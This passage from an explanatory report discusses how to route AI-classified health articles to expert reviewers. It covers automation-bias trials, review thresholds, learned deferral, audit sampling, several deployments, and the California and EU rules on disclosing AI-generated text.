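If reviewers of health articles read everything with the classifier's verdict shown and responded in the same way, inexperienced reviewers would catch 287 of the 360 flagged violations. Reading the 9,160 passed articles would add eight of the 40 violations among them, for a total of 74%. Very experienced reviewers would catch 18 of those 40 and 79% of all violations.

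These figures are only an illustration, since choosing a category for a mammogram is a different task from finding a violation in an article. The AI in the experiment was also wrong far more often than the classifier is when it passes an article. In the running example, only about one pass in 230 is wrong, so reviewers who check passes will nearly always find that the classifier was right, which could make them even less careful.

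Clinicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

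*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Showing reviewers the classifier's verdict can therefore improve their decisions on average but worsen them on the few articles where the classifier is wrong.

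*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, found less cause for concern. Physicians whose patients had used a chatbot wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from other physicians' notes, and the researchers took this as evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting its content. But the comparison didn't test what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong, so the experiments with planted errors are more relevant to a release gate.

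### Countermeasures and their evidence

Asking the classifier to explain itself may not help reviewers see when its reasoning is bad. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites one by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. It would be safer for a compliance classifier to quote the article and cite the exact rule than to write a fluent argument, because the reviewer can check the quotation and the rule.

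A visible warning has done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the warning helped, and the traffic light can't flag an error that the three rating models share with ChatGPT-5.1.

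More experienced reviewers may help. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions did less damage to the accuracy of senior radiologists, but even very experienced radiologists who received them were wrong more often than right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training protected radiology residents from automation bias, though its simulation included only 20 residents.

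Having experts judge the content before they see the classifier's verdict keeps it from influencing their first reading. This may not help when they take a second look, because a reviewer can give in to the classifier out of tiredness or refuse to reconsider out of pride. The organisation should record both verdicts and have another expert settle serious disagreements, without assuming that the first reviewer was right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of hospital quality measures in which nearly half of the discrepancies between AI and human reviewers were human errors.

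Routing can use the same precaution without requiring experts to read everything. The organisation can shuffle the 840 flagged articles with the 1,000 that give doses and hide the classifier's verdicts until the reviewer has recorded a decision, so that the reviewer can't defer to them. It can also plant violations in the queue to check whether the reviewer's attention is slipping.

The risk checklists that Bologna and colleagues proposed for expert raters could also help reviewers notice omissions, but the portal study didn't test them.

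### Setting the threshold by cost

Many classifiers return a score, and the organisation chooses the score at which an article goes to an expert. A lower threshold means fewer missed violations but more articles for experts to review. The right threshold depends on how much harm a published violation does compared with the cost of a review.

Let $q$ be the probability that an article is a violation, $e$ the share of violations that an expert catches, $M$ the cost of publishing a violation and $R$ the cost of a review. Reading the article is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

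$$q \cdot e \cdot M > R \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{R}{e \cdot M}$$

The table shows how many articles experts must read in each group to stop one violation. This number is easier to judge than a monetary cost.

| Group | Articles | Violations | Readings per violation stopped | Expert time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 840 | 360 | 3 | 30 minutes |
| Passed, with doses | 1,000 | 30 | 42 | 7 hours |
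| Passed, without doses | 8,160 | 10 | 1,020 | 170 hours |

If publishing a violation is as bad as losing about 17 hours of expert time, enough for 100 readings, experts should read the first two groups and leave the rest. Even the dose articles may not be worth reading to catch a missing disclaimer. An error that could kill someone justifies 170 hours of reading, and experts should read everything that could contain one. Each criterion needs its own threshold, because a single one would be wrong for most violations.

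The average number of readings per violation can mislead when the organisation moves a threshold. Suppose a lower threshold adds 500 articles to the queue, 20 of them violations. Experts would catch 16 of these, at 31 readings each. The average across the enlarged queue would still be only about four, which understates the reading needed to catch each additional violation.

The formula also works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. About 2% of the articles that score 2% should be violations, and the organisation can check this only with expert labels. A classifier that has learned a false claim will confidently pass articles that repeat it, so routing by confidence alone won't send those articles to an expert. Also routing by topic provides some protection.

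### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold is based only on how likely the classifier is to be wrong, but the expert may be no better. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of unsupported claims and 60% of missing warnings, while a reviewer catches 70% of the claims and 85% of the warnings. Sending that reviewer the claims the classifier scores with low confidence could make the decisions worse.

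Learned deferral trains a system to predict whether the classifier or the expert is more likely to be right. In the method that Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020, the model can either give a verdict or output "defer". Training penalises it for a wrong verdict and for deferring when the expert would have been wrong. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and its collaborators introduced in 2023 and tested on medical images, leaves the existing classifier unchanged. It uses the classifier's past scores, clinicians' past decisions and the correct answers to learn which scores should send a case to a clinician.

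For every training article, a health publisher would need a classifier score, an ordinary reviewer's verdict and a more reliable reference label. If the reviewer's verdict were also the reference, the reviewer would appear to make no mistakes and the system would defer to reviewers too often. The publisher would also need far more violations than a few hundred labelled articles contain. The system would be fitted to the reviewers whose decisions it was trained on, so the publisher would need to check it again when the reviewers change.

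Learned deferral usually assigns each case to one decision-maker. This is efficient, but if an expert and a classifier make different mistakes, having both check the dangerous articles can catch more violations.

### Auditing the articles that passed

If some articles go unread, experts need to audit a sample of those that passed. A random 2% sample of the 9,160 would contain 183 articles and, on average, about 0.8 violations. Because experts catch 80% of the violations they read, they would find none in slightly more than half of such audits, even though 40 violations had passed.

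The same audit would also be slow to reveal a failing classifier. If sensitivity fell to 60%, 160 violations would pass and a 2% sample would contain about three. Experts would typically find two or three of them, but more than a quarter of audits would find one or none, a result that could easily occur with a working classifier.

Audits must therefore oversample risky articles. If all 183 readings came from the 1,000 articles that mention doses and passed the classifier, experts could expect to see five or six violations and catch four of them. Audits could also oversample articles affected by a recent rule change and articles that passed after several failed drafts.

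As with any stratified sample, experts should still read some of the remaining articles, and the organisation has to weight the results before estimating the violation rate. If experts find a violation in an audit, the organisation should search for similar articles. If one article gives an outdated dose limit, others from the same generator probably do too.

### A German audit of 56,198 pages

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* describes routing at scale. Its author, Martin Möller, analysed 56,198 public pages from 84 insurers' websites and sub-sites as they stood in May 2026. Fixed rules and an inexpensive model first sorted the pages. A more thorough model then reviewed 18,215 of them, with extracts from health advertising or insurance law where relevant, and the other 37,983 received lower priority.

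The workflow produced 35,998 records, each describing a passage that might need attention, and sent 21,452 of them to a queue for case-by-case review. At ten minutes per record, reviewing the queue would take about 3,600 hours, compared with about 9,400 hours to read every page at ten minutes per page. The records aren't confirmed errors, and Möller requires a person to check the quotation, context, source and possible counterarguments before anyone makes a public claim about a page or insurer.

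One safeguard that would be easy to copy used software to check whether each passage the model quoted was on the page. The software couldn't find 4,631 of the passages, or 13%. Another safeguard covers laws or guidelines that changed after the page's last update or the model's training. The page and the model may then contain the same outdated information, so selected changes trigger a check against the source.

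To test the routing, Möller had Gemini 3.1 Pro examine 300 lower-priority pages, weighted toward the kinds likely to have problems. Gemini found a possible problem on 100 of them. That rate can't be applied to all 37,983 pages because the sample wasn't random, and no expert confirmed the findings. Still, the result shows that lower-priority pages can't be assumed to be compliant.

Two models also reviewed the same 182 flagged cases and agreed on 75.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.53. Möller treats this only as a measure of consistency. Without expert labels, the audit can't show how many violations the workflow finds or misses, so it supports using models to set the order of review but not dropping the review.

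### Flo Health and the Shanghai tagging system

Flo Health, which runs a women's health app, has worked with Amazon Web Services on a tool for checking its articles. The only published results are the companies' own, in AWS's *Scaling medical content review at Flo Health using Amazon Bedrock (Part 1)*. The tool splits an article into paragraphs, checks each against the relevant rules, and suggests a revision for any that fail. Users can have it check one rule at a time for greater accuracy. Medical experts make the final decision.

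The companies report 80% accuracy and over 90% recall in finding content that needs updating. They describe this as a proof of concept and don't say how many texts there were, what share needed updating or how experts labeled them. If these rates held for the 10,000 articles in the running example, the tool would make 2,000 errors, of which at most 40 would be misses. The other 1,960 or more would be false alarms, four times as many as with the example's classifier, and could mean a lot of extra reading. Checking paragraphs separately may also make it harder to notice that a warning is missing from the whole article.

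The Shanghai Municipal Center for Health Promotion uses a model for a less risky job, labelling health education material by topic. *Automated Multitier Tagging of Chinese Online Health Education Resources* (2025) compared the system's tags with those of non-expert staff on 1,000 items. Agreement between the system and staff, measured by kappa, was 0.54, compared with 0.32 between two staff members on 100 of the items.

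The comparison favours the system. For the first figure, staff wrote keywords freely and two specialists matched these to the official list of more than 90,000 tags. For the second, staff had to choose from that list themselves, which is harder to do consistently. An expert, the study's senior author, also checked 50 items to which the system had added tags that staff hadn't used, and approved the additions in 45. The check didn't cover tags that the system failed to add.

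Neither kappa concerns compliance. Compliance errors are more serious than tagging errors, because wrongly passing an article can expose a reader to harm rather than just make the article harder to find. But a tagging system could help route articles by risk by identifying those that mention doses, pregnancy or children. The organisation would then have to measure how often the system misses those topics.

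### MedJUDGE's risk tiers

Li and colleagues, after reviewing 49 studies of automated judges, proposed a framework called MedJUDGE that ties the amount of checking to the possible harm. (MedVAL's risk levels, by contrast, grade the errors in a single text.)

| | Tier A: low risk | Tier B: moderate risk | Tier C: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on patients | None directly | Indirect | May directly inform care |
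| Example | Summarising research | Checking clinical documentation | Triage or medication alerts |
| Expert validation | Panel at one site | Specialists at several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Monitoring | Fixed model version | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous, with known test cases |
| Maximum system error | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Tier B requires a person to verify the output before any clinical use, which in effect rules out releasing text solely because it passed the classifier. Li and colleagues don't say which tier published health articles belong in. The tier should depend on an article's possible effect, not on the department that produced it. Readers may act on an article without seeing a clinician, so there is a good case for putting one that gives doses in Tier C, while one on the history of vaccination could go in a lower tier.

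The framework's bias tests are useful at any tier. The judge's scores should vary by less than 5% when the order of the texts or the scoring scale changes, and their correlation with text length should be below 0.2. At Tiers B and C, deployment should stop if a critical risk has not been tested, such as the judge failing to recognise how severe an error is.

The limits on system error are less useful for a release gate. The classifier in the running example is wrong on 5.2% of articles and would fail the Tier C limit, while a classifier that passed every article would be wrong on 4% and would meet it. Separate limits for missed violations and false alarms would avoid this problem. Li and colleagues present all these limits as starting points that need testing.

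They also calculate that three judges in sequence, each wrong 15% of the time, have a 39% chance of making at least one error if their errors are independent. They say that correlated errors increase this figure, but at their suggested correlation of 0.6, their formula lowers it to about 19%. When errors are correlated, the judges tend to make them on the same texts, so fewer texts are affected, but correlation is a danger when judges are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

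MedJUDGE also calls for a formal review if people override more than 15% of a judge's verdicts. In the running example, experts should override 57% of flags (480 of 840) even when the classifier is working as expected. The organisation should therefore set separate expected override rates for flags and passes. A falling override rate could mean that reviewers have stopped checking.

### Laws that depend on human review

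Some laws treat text differently if a person has reviewed it. When health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires the messages to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a person. The California Health and Safety Code's *Section § 1339.75* waives both requirements if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the provision as existing law in August 2026.

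A classifier's pass doesn't meet that condition. If a clinic sent 10,000 such messages and providers read only the 840 that the classifier flagged, the other 9,160 would need the disclaimer. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the rule (Medical Board of California, 2024). The law normally doesn't cover a general article on a publisher's website because it doesn't concern a particular patient's clinical information.

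Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text, including articles, that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes responsibility for it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026) set out its interpretation in guidelines on 20 July, but these apply only once formally adopted in all language versions.

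According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines count public health as a matter of public interest and require substantive human review, "not a cursory check". A publisher that relies on a classifier for most of its articles would therefore have to label the unread ones as AI-generated. Having a reviewer simply click "approve" on articles the classifier has passed probably wouldn't be enough to avoid the label.

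Neither law requires the reviewer to catch a particular share of errors, and a disclaimer doesn't make a dangerous article safe. Stephenson Harwood notes that the European exemption ends if AI materially changes the text after a person has signed it off. Automated rewriting should therefore come before the expert's review, and any article that a model substantially rewrites afterwards should go back to the expert.
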